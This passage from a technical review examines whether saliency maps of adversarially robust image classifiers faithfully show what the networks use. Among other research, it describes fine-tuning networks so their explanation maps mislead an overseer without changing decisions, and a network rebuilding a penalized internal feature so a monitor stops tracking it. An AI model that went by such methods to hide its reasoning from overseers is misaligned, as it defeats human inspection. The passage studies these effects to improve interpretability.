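$$\nabla_x \log p(i\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid i) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x\mid j)$$

Each gradient on the right is the direction that makes the image more typical of one class. These gradients all lie along the data manifold, so their combination does too. If the background is unrelated to the class, it contributes the same vector $d$ to each gradient, and since the probabilities $p(j\mid x)$ sum to 1, its total contribution is $d - d = 0$. Only the parts of the image that carry information about the class remain. Srinivas and colleagues call those parts the signal and the rest the distractor.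 They hypothesize that gradients look human-like exactly when they lie on the manifold of the signal.

They tested this with handwritten digits, placing the same letter "A" above or below each digit as a distractor. They added noise to the digit alone or to the letter alone. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to it. The test is clean because they knew in advance which pixels mattered, but it is easy because the letter carried no information about the digit.

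The signal is defined statistically, so it need not match what a person thinks is relevant. If the color of the water helps to tell ferries from barges, it is part of the signal, and the best possible classifier's gradient includes it. The theory does not distinguish cues that an overseer would approve of from shortcuts. Srinivas and colleagues also note that with many varied classes, backgrounds tend to correlate with the class, so there may be no distractor left to exclude from the gradient.

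### Far from the data

The theorem and the tests concern modest changes to natural images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined inputs much farther away. They started from random static and followed the gradient for a chosen class until the network gave that class a probability above 90%. After collecting many such images, they measured how many dimensions the images spread across with the participation ratio:

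$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along their $j$-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 3,072 if CIFAR-10-sized images vary equally along all directions.

Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class have a ratio of about 10. For a standard network, the images that it confidently assigned to a class had a ratio of about 3,060. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robustness rose, but even the most robust ones had a ratio of about 250. A network that resisted 43% of attacks still produced unrecognizable images for every class. Only the most robust networks produced recognizable images, and only for a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer.

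A network can therefore have natural-looking gradients at photographs and still confidently label static as a cat. This is consistent with the realistic pictures that Santurkar and colleagues synthesized, because their searches started from a blurry image fitted to the class. An overseer can't tell from a gradient map at a photograph how the network treats inputs unlike any photograph, and may need to know that too.

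### Patterns that people cannot see

In the two-pixel model, the sensitivity that training removed was useless. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of a standard network's strange sensitivity is useful. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labeled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label:

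$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is a robust feature if some correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on unmodified inputs, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label with a small change to the input. Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features alike if they predict the label, whether or not a person could see them.

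To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that looked mislabeled. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, changed it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and added it to a new training set with the label "cat". Every image in this set still looked like its original class to a person, so the imperceptible changes linked it to its new label. They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

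| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet with a few broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. The last row gives the strongest evidence, because in that version all dogs might be relabeled "cats". A network that learned from the visible shape would then wrongly call every dog in the test a cat. The networks were right far more often than guessing would explain, so they must have learned from something else. The fixed relabeling also answers an objection to the random version, that the changes might have carried faint traces of visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis that found a small effect of this kind. With fixed relabeling, such traces would lower the score, because visible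 features point to the wrong class.

They also ran the reverse experiment. For each training photograph, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until a robust network's internal representation of it matched its representation of the photograph. This kept the features that the robust network used and scrambled most others. A new network trained on the resulting images, without adversarial training, was accurate and considerably robust. When they built the images from a standard network's representation instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

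On this evidence, a standard network's noisy gradient may correctly reflect features that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as networks rely on such features. They add that methods that clean up a standard network's gradient map hide features the network uses. If so, an overseer who prefers the cleaner map is less informed about the network.

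### Useless sensitivity or hidden evidence?

The relabeling experiment shows that standard networks respond to invisible patterns that predict the label, but it does not show that the speckle in a particular map consists of those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples that exploit no predictive feature, so networks can also be sensitive to patterns that do not predict the label.

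Removing the two kinds has different consequences. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed a model in which the classes are two clouds of points with averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier has gradient $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Let pixel 1 average $\pm 1$ with variance 1, and pixel 2 average $\pm 0.1$ with variance 0.01. Each average is one standard deviation from zero, so the two pixels are equally informative. The gradient is $(1, 10)$, so its map shows almost only pixel 2, where the difference between the classes is hard to see. Pixel 2 belongs on the map because it provides half of the classifier's evidence.

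Ilyas and colleagues proved that training against $\ell_2$ attacks replaces $\Sigma$ in this classifier with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda$ shrinks as the training budget grows. Taking $\lambda = 1$ as an illustration, the gradient becomes about $(0.38, 0.09)$. The angle between it and the line joining the two class averages drops from 79 to 8 degrees, so the map now resembles the visible difference between the classes. Accuracy falls from 92% to 85%, because the classifier has given up most of the evidence in pixel 2. In the earlier two-pixel model the map improved for free.

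By this test, most of the early improvement in the maps seems to come from removing useless sensitivity. In the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, gradients became more human-like before accuracy fell steeply. The smallest training budget that Aggarwal and colleagues used also cleaned up the maps without reducing accuracy. The inference is not certain, because a network might replace a fragile pattern with a sturdier one that predicts equally well. The autoencoder can't rule this out. If a faint but predictive pattern is missing from its 128-number code, a change to that pattern counts as off-manifold, even though real images vary in that way.

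### Gradients that line up with the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered an explanation that needs no manifold. Take a linear classifier that decides by the sign of $\langle x, z\rangle$, the sum of the pixel values $x$ weighted by $z$. The smallest change that flips its answer has length

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|}$$

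The gradient of this classifier's score is $z$, so the same formula also measures how well the gradient lines up with the image. Etmann and colleagues call this the alignment. For a given image, a linear classifier can become more robust only if its gradient becomes more like the image, up to a change of sign.

Deep networks break this equality, partly because each layer adds constants called biases. Etmann and colleagues bounded the resulting gap and then trained networks with gradient penalties of increasing strength. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness, but on handwritten digits it rose and then leveled off.

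The relation was much weaker for individual images. Within a single network trained on digits, images with better-aligned gradients were also harder to attack, but there was no visible correlation within a single ImageNet network. So a reviewer who sees a map that closely resembles its photograph can't conclude that the prediction is harder to overturn than another.

Etmann and colleagues also caution against treating alignment as interpretability. The black background of a digit image has value zero, so it adds nothing to $\langle x, z\rangle$, even if the map correctly marks an empty area as important because a stroke there would change the answer. The measure also depends on how the image is stored, including color space and normalization. Resembling any part of the picture raises a gradient's score, even if that part is unrelated to the class.

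### Why some robust maps are mostly empty

Many robust networks also have sparse maps, with a few strong pixels and little elsewhere. The cause appears to be the shape of the attack. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker may move every pixel by $\epsilon$. For a small budget, the largest possible change in the output is about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta = \epsilon\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| = \epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$$

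Training against such attacks penalizes the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of its absolute values. The gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ have the same ordinary length, 5, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 7 and 5. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can do less damage when the gradient is $(5, 0)$, so training favors gradients with zeros.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked this out for networks with one layer. Let $a$ be the average agreement between a feature and the label, counted as positive if the feature's weight already has the right sign. For a feature independent of the others given the label, they showed that one training step changes the size of its weight, on average, by at most

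$$\bar{g}\,(a - \epsilon)$$

where $\bar{g}$ is never negative. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a feature of strength 0.02 loses weight, while one of strength 0.5 can gain it. In a one-layer network, the integrated-gradients score of each input is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so small weights lead directly to sparse attributions.

They then measured the effect with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer inputs hold most of the attribution. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised a deep network's index by 0.081 and lowered its accuracy by 0.57 points. An $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights, the usual way to make them sparse, raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51 points. On a table of mushroom characteristics, both methods raised the index of a one-layer model by 0.06. Sparse weights therefore seem to explain sparse maps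 in simple models but not in deep ones.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with two layers and worked with the gradient instead of the weights. They studied a close relative of adversarial training as the data and the width of the network grow and the budget shrinks toward zero. In that limit, training selects a classifier with the lowest achievable loss and, among those, one that minimizes

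$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 + \alpha\,C(f)$$

where $C$ measures the complexity of the function and $\alpha$ its relative importance. In other words, where several classifiers fit the data equally well, training picks one with a small $\ell_1$ gradient. The proof does not cover deeper networks or, for most losses, the original form of adversarial training.

Experiments on deeper networks agree with the theory. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lunk and colleagues found sparser gradients even at small budgets that left accuracy close to that of standard training. As the theory predicts, training against $\ell_2$ attacks did not raise one of their two measures of sparsity. But Srinivas and colleagues also used $\ell_2$ attacks and still obtained gradients that resembled the data, so a map need not be sparse to look human-like. How sparse a map looks depends in part on which attack the trainer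 chose, so two equally robust networks can differ in sparsity.

### The same gradient from different internals

These explanations all attribute the resemblance to the function the network has learned, meaning how its outputs depend on its inputs, which supports the second premise. Experiments in the reverse direction support it too. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to have interpretable gradients and found that they became more robust. Ganz and colleagues later found the same. Some of that gain may come from smaller gradients, since Etmann and colleagues warn that rewarding alignment during training can also shrink the gradient, which makes a network more robust by itself.

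Two networks can compute the same function through different mechanisms. Suppose one network reads pixel 1 directly and outputs $x_1$. Another has two internal units, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and outputs their average, which is also $x_1$. Both networks have the gradient $(1, 0)$, and so the same clean map, and they give the same output under any attack on the inputs. But in the second network both units respond to pixel 2, and their responses cancel only at the output. Someone who relied on the map to learn what each unit does would be misled about the second network, and would have to look inside to tell the two networks apart.

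## Whether an explanation can look right and say nothing about the decision

Two networks with different internals can have the same clean map. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed with a few lines of algebra that two networks can also give identical outputs for every input and have completely different maps. A map that resembles the object may therefore have little to do with the decision.

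### The same probabilities with a different map

A classifier first computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

With two classes and scores of $(2, 0)$, the first class gets a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$, or about 0.88. Scores of $(7, 5)$ give the same probability, because the extra factor of $e^5$ cancels. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. The amount added can be any function $g(x)$ of the image $x$, as long as it is the same for every class. Adding $g$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the gradient of each class score from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$.

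Suppose an image has two pixels, both equal to 1, and the scores are $f_1 = 2x_1$ and $f_2 = 0$. The scores are then $(2, 0)$ and the gradient of the first score is $(2, 0)$, so the map shows only pixel 1. Adding $g(x) = 5x_2$ to both scores changes them to $(7, 5)$ and the gradient to $(2, 5)$. The map is now brightest at pixel 2, which has no effect on the probabilities in either version. With a suitable $g$, someone could make the map show almost any picture.

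In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier, by adding ten times the summed activations at the top-left corner of the last pooling layer to every class score. This left the output probabilities unchanged. They then drew heat maps with Grad-CAM, a common method that combines a late layer's activations with the gradient of a class score with respect to them. On a photograph with a soccer ball, the original network's map marked the ball, but the altered network's map marked the upper-left corner, as it also did for other classes. Further training would not remove the added term, because the loss does not depend on it.

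Adversarial training doesn't remove it either. The loss depends on the scores only through the probabilities, for both attacked and ordinary images, so $g$ drops out of the training objective. Two equally robust networks could therefore have score gradients that look nothing alike.

### A model of the data inside the classifier

If training leaves $g$ free, it is odd that score gradients look like anything at all. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by reading the class scores as a probability model of images:

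$$p(x, i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives back the softmax, so this model always agrees with the classifier's outputs. If all classes are equally common, taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes the constants:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) = \nabla_x f_i(x)$$

The score gradient is then the direction that makes the image more typical of class $i$, according to a model of the data that nobody set out to train. Srinivas and Fleuret call this model the implicit density model. They hypothesized that score gradients look recognizable when it is close to the real distribution of images.

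An overseer who wants to know why a network chose "cat" over "dog" needs to look at the difference between the two scores, because the choice depends on it. The gradient of the cat score alone can show what cats look like, including fur and eyes that dogs also have, without showing what separated the two classes.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the hypothesis by training the implicit model directly with a method called score matching. It adjusts the network until the gradient of its log density matches that of the real data. The real gradient is unknown, but an equivalent objective does not need it:

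$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{trace}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\nabla_x \log p(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Minimizing the first term bends the density downward around real images, and minimizing the second flattens it there, so real images end up near peaks. Calculating the curvature exactly takes a lot of computation, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it by adding a little noise to the image and checking how much the class score changed. In effect, they trained the score to fall when noise is added.

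They compared four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version was trained in the opposite way, which made its implicit model worse. They measured the quality of each implicit model by synthesizing images from the network's score gradient and testing whether a separately trained classifier could identify them.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Synthesized images identified correctly (%) |
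|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

Gradients looked much more recognizable after training with score matching or the gradient penalty than after standard training, and the opposite training gave the noisiest ones. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points with score matching, although it fell less with other settings. The network with the noisiest gradients was more accurate than the score-matched one, so an overseer could not have ranked these networks by accuracy by looking at their gradients.

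Srinivas and Fleuret also ran a deletion test. They replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least important with the image's average color and measured how accurate the network remained. The networks trained with score matching and the gradient penalty did best, but they might just tolerate missing pixels better. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used all four sets of maps to delete pixels from images shown to the standard network. It stayed more accurate with the maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks than with its own. They take this as evidence that the gradients explain more. But those maps were computed from other networks, so their success can hardly be due to the standard network's particular way of deciding. They may do well because they mark where objects are.

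Srinivas and Fleuret interpret a classifier's class scores as an implicit density model of its inputs. Under this interpretation, images synthesized by raising a class score are close to samples from that model, so they may not explain how the classifier decides. A deletion test that tracks the class score has the same problem, and Srinivas and Fleuret recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead. They advise either not using gradients of the class score for interpretation, or using them only on networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty. They conjecture that adversarial training acts much like score matching, but did not test it.

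### Maps that survive random weights

A map can also look right because of the method used to draw it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps change when a network loses everything it has learned. They replaced the weights of an ImageNet classifier with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output down, and redrew the maps at each stage. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through the network, draws crisp outlines. These stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random.

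In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network cannot have learned what distinguishes a zero from other digits, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit. The researchers compare this to assigning random diagnoses to CT scans. If the explanations stay the same, those explanations did not show how the scans relate to the diagnoses. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

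Randomizing several blocks of the network left a bird visible in the integrated gradients map, although the signs of the values no longer matched the original map. The bird remained visible because integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the image's difference from the baseline, so even a random gradient leaves a noisy copy of the image.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Tsipras and colleagues used plain gradients to compare robust and standard networks, so the difference they found does not come from a method that only detects edges. But passing means only that a map depends on the network's weights, not that it correctly shows what the network uses.

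Failing the weight test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, where only one object determined the label. Guided backpropagation then marked that object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. When an image contains only one object, a correct map and an edge detector may mark much the same pixels, so the test can't distinguish them.

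### Networks altered to hide their evidence

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that a developer could mislead an overseer on purpose. They fine-tuned networks with a second term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{fool}}$$

The first term keeps the classifications correct, and the second is small when the explanation looks the way the developer wants. In one version, the second term pushed the map toward the border of the image, wherever the object was. With Grad-CAM as the target, this worked on a ResNet-50 for 97.3% of 10,000 test photographs, and accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%. Another version swapped the explanations for two classes, so that the map for "elephant" marked a fire truck elsewhere in the picture. This worked on two of three architectures.

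A deletion test on one altered network checked whether the evidence it used had changed along with the map. When parts of each image were removed in the order given by the original map, the altered and original networks responded almost identically, which suggests that both still relied on the same parts. Deletions in the order given by the altered map had less effect than deletions in random order.

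They also tried the attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, continuing the adversarial training while they changed the map. The heat map moved to the border, and accuracy stayed about the same on both ordinary and attacked images. Robustness therefore does not prevent someone from falsifying a Grad-CAM map. SmoothGrad was much harder to fool. Producing convincing false maps lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five best guesses, by about 10 points.

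Heo and colleagues give the example of a developer whose income classifier relies on race and sex, and who hides this from a regulator by changing the explanation without fixing the bias. An overseer who has only the altered network and its maps would find nothing wrong. Grad-CAM had passed the checks of Adebayo and colleagues, so those checks don't protect against this.

### What the shift leaves alone

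The algebra of Srinivas and Fleuret applies to the gradient of a class score. The gradient of the loss is different:

$$\nabla_x L_i = -\nabla_x f_i + \sum_j p_j \nabla_x f_j$$

Adding $g$ to every score contributes $-\nabla g$ to the first term of the loss gradient and, because the probabilities sum to 1, $\nabla g$ to the second. These cancel, so the loss gradient doesn't change. In the two-pixel example, it stays at about $(-0.24, 0)$ for the first class. Tsipras and colleagues used loss gradients when they first compared robust and standard networks, and Santurkar and colleagues minimized the loss to synthesize images, so the shift cannot have produced either result.

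Srinivas and Fleuret show that loss gradients can also mislead because two networks that behave almost identically can have very different gradients. For example, one network's loss might differ from the other's only by a ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, where $x$ is one pixel's value. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.001, but it can change the slope by $m\epsilon = 10$. Loss gradients are also close to zero when a network is confident, so small irregularities can dominate the map.

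Adversarial training would do little to remove such a ripple, since an attacker could gain at most 0.002 from it. A direct penalty on the gradient would remove it. Averaging over noisy copies would smooth it out, which is consistent with the trouble Heo and colleagues had with SmoothGrad.

These constructions show that an explanation can be made to mislead, but ordinary training may never produce one that does. Lerma and Lucas added their term by hand, and Heo and colleagues needed a loss that rewarded false maps. Adversarial training contains no term for the explanation, so it has no comparable pressure toward a misleading one. Lerma and Lucas think a harmful shift could arise by accident, because training does nothing to discourage it, but they give no example. The constructions give developers inspecting their own robust networks a reason to use loss gradients and to check them. They also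 mean that an outside overseer who cannot trust the developer cannot accept a clean map as proof.

### Training for the look also changes the network

If a recognizable gradient were only decoration, training a network to have one should leave its behavior alone. Noack and colleagues trained networks on the following loss, where $I(x)$ is a target map for each image:

$$L_{\text{class}} - \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla_x f_y(x),\, I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \big\|\nabla_x f_y(x)\big\|$$

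The second term rewards the gradient for pointing in the same direction as the target, and the third keeps the gradient small. They took the best targets from an adversarially trained network, using SmoothGrad and setting the weaker values to zero. To separate the effect of the target's pattern from the effect of a smaller gradient, they also trained networks on targets with shuffled pixels. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ attack of budget 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

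| Training | Unaltered images (%) | Attacked images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00 | 0.01 |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.41 | 2.51 |
| Robust network's maps, shuffled | 85.70 | 1.87 |
| Standard network's maps | 84.39 | 1.84 |
| Robust network's maps | 85.69 | 14.25 |
| Adversarial training | 90.34 | 25.37 |

Shrinking the gradient improves robustness a little, but most of the improvement depends on the content of the target maps. Penalizing gradient size alone produced even smaller gradients than the target maps did, but less robustness.

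Noack and colleagues trained only the gradient of the correct class's score. A network could have matched every target by adding the same suitable $g(x)$ to all its scores, which would have left every probability unchanged. The networks became more robust, so they had not simply learned such a shift. However, the targets came from a robust network and may have passed on some of what that network had learned.

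Ganz and colleagues avoided this by using targets that involve no robust network. Their crudest target points from the image toward the average of all training images in a class. For their best target, they used a diffusion model and subtracted the direction that makes an image more typical of images in general from the direction that makes it more typical of a class. They set a target for every class at each image. A shared $g$ adds the same vector to every class's gradient, so it cannot match several different targets at once.

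On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 classified none of the attacked images correctly under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Training toward class averages raised accuracy under attack to 47.25%, and the diffusion targets raised it to 55.39%, compared with 60.82% for adversarial training against $\ell_2$ attacks. Accuracy under attack rose steadily with the weight on alignment, from 22.53% at the lowest nonzero weight to 55.39% at the highest. But accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.61% to 78.56%. For a vision transformer trained from scratch, accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 80.51% to 81.28%.

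So the look of a network's gradient is linked to the network's robustness, and is not purely cosmetic. Training the gradient to point toward the average picture of a horse made a network much harder to attack, even though that direction contains no information about what any network relies on. This result doesn't show whether the resulting map is faithful.

### Training explanations to match human annotations

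Researchers also train a network's explanations directly, hoping that if it gives the expected reasons, it will come to base its decisions on them. Explanation-guided learning adds a loss term that compares the network's attribution with a human annotation, such as an outline of the object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an early version by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, who penalized input gradients wherever people had marked the input as irrelevant.

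Developers now apply the idea beyond image classifiers. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) aligns a robot policy's attention with expert masks of the objects in its task. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) includes an agent that operates graphical interfaces, and reports that attributions and task performance improved. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) takes models that judge other models' answers and trains them to give human-like reasons as well as correct verdicts. This training also improved their performance. Even the strongest models the paper tested agreed with human reasons less than 40% of the time.

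Better agreement with an annotation does not show that the network has changed what it uses to decide. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether better agreement comes with such a change, using images whose shortcuts they controlled. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and asked networks to identify the clothing. In training, one of three shortcuts predicted the answer: a colored patch in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the main test, the shortcut was assigned at random.

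They compared two ways of using an outline of the clothing. One constrains the attribution, either by penalizing anything outside the outline or by matching the map to it. The other changes the training images, for example by showing the network the clothing with everything else removed. Dembinsky and colleagues then measured four outcomes:

- Plausibility, which corresponds to legibility here, was the share of the attribution that fell on the clothing.
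- Shortcut robustness was accuracy once the shortcut no longer predicted the answer.
- Reliance was accuracy on images showing only the clothing, compared with accuracy on images showing only the shortcut.
- Fidelity, their word for faithfulness, was how well the map's ranking of pixels predicted the effect of removing them.

Constraining the attribution raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Changing the images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. Changing the images worked best for patches and backgrounds, which one can cut away, and less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing. Neither approach reliably improved fidelity. When backgrounds were strongly predictive, training on the clothing alone made a ResNet-18 more accurate and less dependent on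 the background, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods tested.

With one combination of all four training terms, accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility all improved, but fidelity fell. A network that relies on a colored patch can start with a highly faithful map, because the map marks the patch. Training may then move the map onto the clothing faster than it moves the network's reliance, which would lower fidelity. In that case, an overseer looking at the maps would overestimate how much the training had fixed.

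Dembinsky and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it. They expect the same problem in language models' written reasoning. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a related effect inside networks. When training penalized the internal direction that carried an unwanted feature, the network rebuilt the feature in other directions. In a test on harmlessness, the feature's direction rotated by up to 62 degrees, so a monitor fixed on the original direction would no longer have tracked the feature.

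The clothing experiment used artificial shortcuts, and other work is more favorable. *CAMAL* (2026) trains attention maps to match human-verified outlines and reports improvements in both alignment and faithfulness. The clothing experiment also did not include adversarial training, which does not optimize the map and is therefore less exposed to Goodhart's law. That advantage shrinks if developers choose among robust networks by how good their maps look, and it disappears if they add the map to the loss.

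*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains on attacked images, keeps the Grad-CAM map stable under attack, and pushes the map to resemble a reference image. To avoid the cost of human annotation, the reference is a grayscale copy of the input, so the training itself pushes the map to look like the photograph. It also treats bright areas as important, so a white wall counts for more than a black dog in front of it.

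On eight sets of photographs, networks trained with the method were between 42% and 98% accurate under attack, compared with between 4% and 39% for ordinary training. The two faithfulness tests gave conflicting results. Removing the highlighted regions lowered the network's confidence more than it did with ordinary training on seven of the eight sets, which is an improvement. But keeping only those regions preserved less of its confidence, also on seven of the eight. The new networks may need more of the picture than their maps highlight.

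## Whether attributions on robust networks point to what the network uses

The third premise is that explanations show what the network uses. A simple test is to blank out the pixels that an attribution map marks as important and see whether accuracy falls. But the network wasn't trained on partly blank images, so accuracy may fall only because they are unfamiliar. A test called remove-and-retrain avoids this problem by training a new network on the altered images. If the new network also does badly, the missing pixels held information about the class that the rest of the image couldn't replace.

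Kim and colleagues applied this test to small networks trained on CIFAR-10. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with those that the loss gradient ranked highest, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from random deletion. They also ran the test in reverse, deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should reduce accuracy only slightly if the ranking is good. The stronger the attacks used in training, the better the gradients scored, except for the plain gradient of networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks in the reverse test. Apart from that case, better scores almost always came with lower accuracy on unaltered images.

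In 2021, Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues ran the remove-and-retrain test on networks with several kinds of defense. Adversarial training and a penalty on the network's derivatives produced readable attribution maps that scored well on the test. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs, produced unreadable maps that scored poorly. The readable maps were therefore also the more faithful ones, though the study covered only a handful of networks.

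### Comparing both ends of the ranking

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made the test stricter by comparing the two ends of a map's ranking directly. Suppose a map $\mathcal{A}$ ranks the pixels of every image. One new network trains on images that keep only the top $k$ percent, with everything else set to zero, and another trains on images that keep only the bottom $k$ percent. Their score, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

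$$\text{DiffROAR}(\mathcal{A},k) = \text{PredPower}(\mathcal{A}_k^{\text{top}}) - \text{PredPower}(\mathcal{A}_k^{\text{bot}})$$

PredPower is the best accuracy that a network of a given architecture can reach using only a chosen set of pixels. Shah and colleagues estimated it by retraining networks on those pixels. The score is the PredPower of the top-ranked pixels minus that of the bottom-ranked pixels. If the top 10% gave 50% accuracy and the bottom 10% gave 60%, the score would be −10 points, and the attribution map would have ranked the less informative pixels higher. A random ranking scores zero on average.

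They tested four datasets, repeating each measurement five times:

| Dataset | Network | Score after standard training | Score after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and much higher |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Two hidden layers | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative when $k$ is under 40% | Positive |
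| ImageNet, ten broad classes | ResNet-18 | Negative when $k$ is under 40% | Positive |

The negative scores are surprising because they mean that, on photographs, the pixels where a standard ResNet had its largest gradients were less useful for telling the classes apart than the pixels where it had its smallest. Robust networks also scored much higher than standard ones, by roughly 10 to 30 points on SVHN with 10% of the pixels kept. In three other architectures, with 20% kept, standard networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, and robust networks scored about 15.

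Training with larger perturbation budgets raised the DiffROAR score on all four datasets. Aggarwal and colleagues' gradient maps had looked equally good at every budget, so DiffROAR seems to detect a difference that people can't see in the maps. The main experiments ranked pixels by the gradient of a class score, but Shah and colleagues found the same pattern on photographs with loss gradients, so a shift shared by all the class scores cannot explain the pattern.

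### Information in the pixels or use by the network

Shah and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of retraining. The test measures the accuracy of a new network, so it shows how much information about the class the kept pixels contain. It reflects what the original network used only if both networks learn the same features.

Suppose the classifier that tells ferries from barges by the color of the water is given a map that wrongly marks the hull. The map would still score high, because a new network can learn to tell the ships apart by their hulls. A map that outlined the main object would probably score well too. Shah and colleagues compared the gradients with random rankings and with the rankings of linear models, but neither comparison would detect a map of this kind.

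Low scores are open to the same doubt. A standard network may rely on a faint pattern spread over many pixels, and a new network given only a tenth of those pixels may be unable to recover it, so an accurate map could still score badly.

Shah and colleagues also calculated the score without retraining. The standard ResNets still failed and the robust ones still passed, but with the simpler networks, both standard and robust versions passed, so part of the advantage of robust networks depends on retraining. Shah and colleagues put less weight on these results because the half-blank images were unlike anything in training. That is reasonable, since such images may distort the score, but the test with retraining may measure the wrong thing.

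### Images with a known answer

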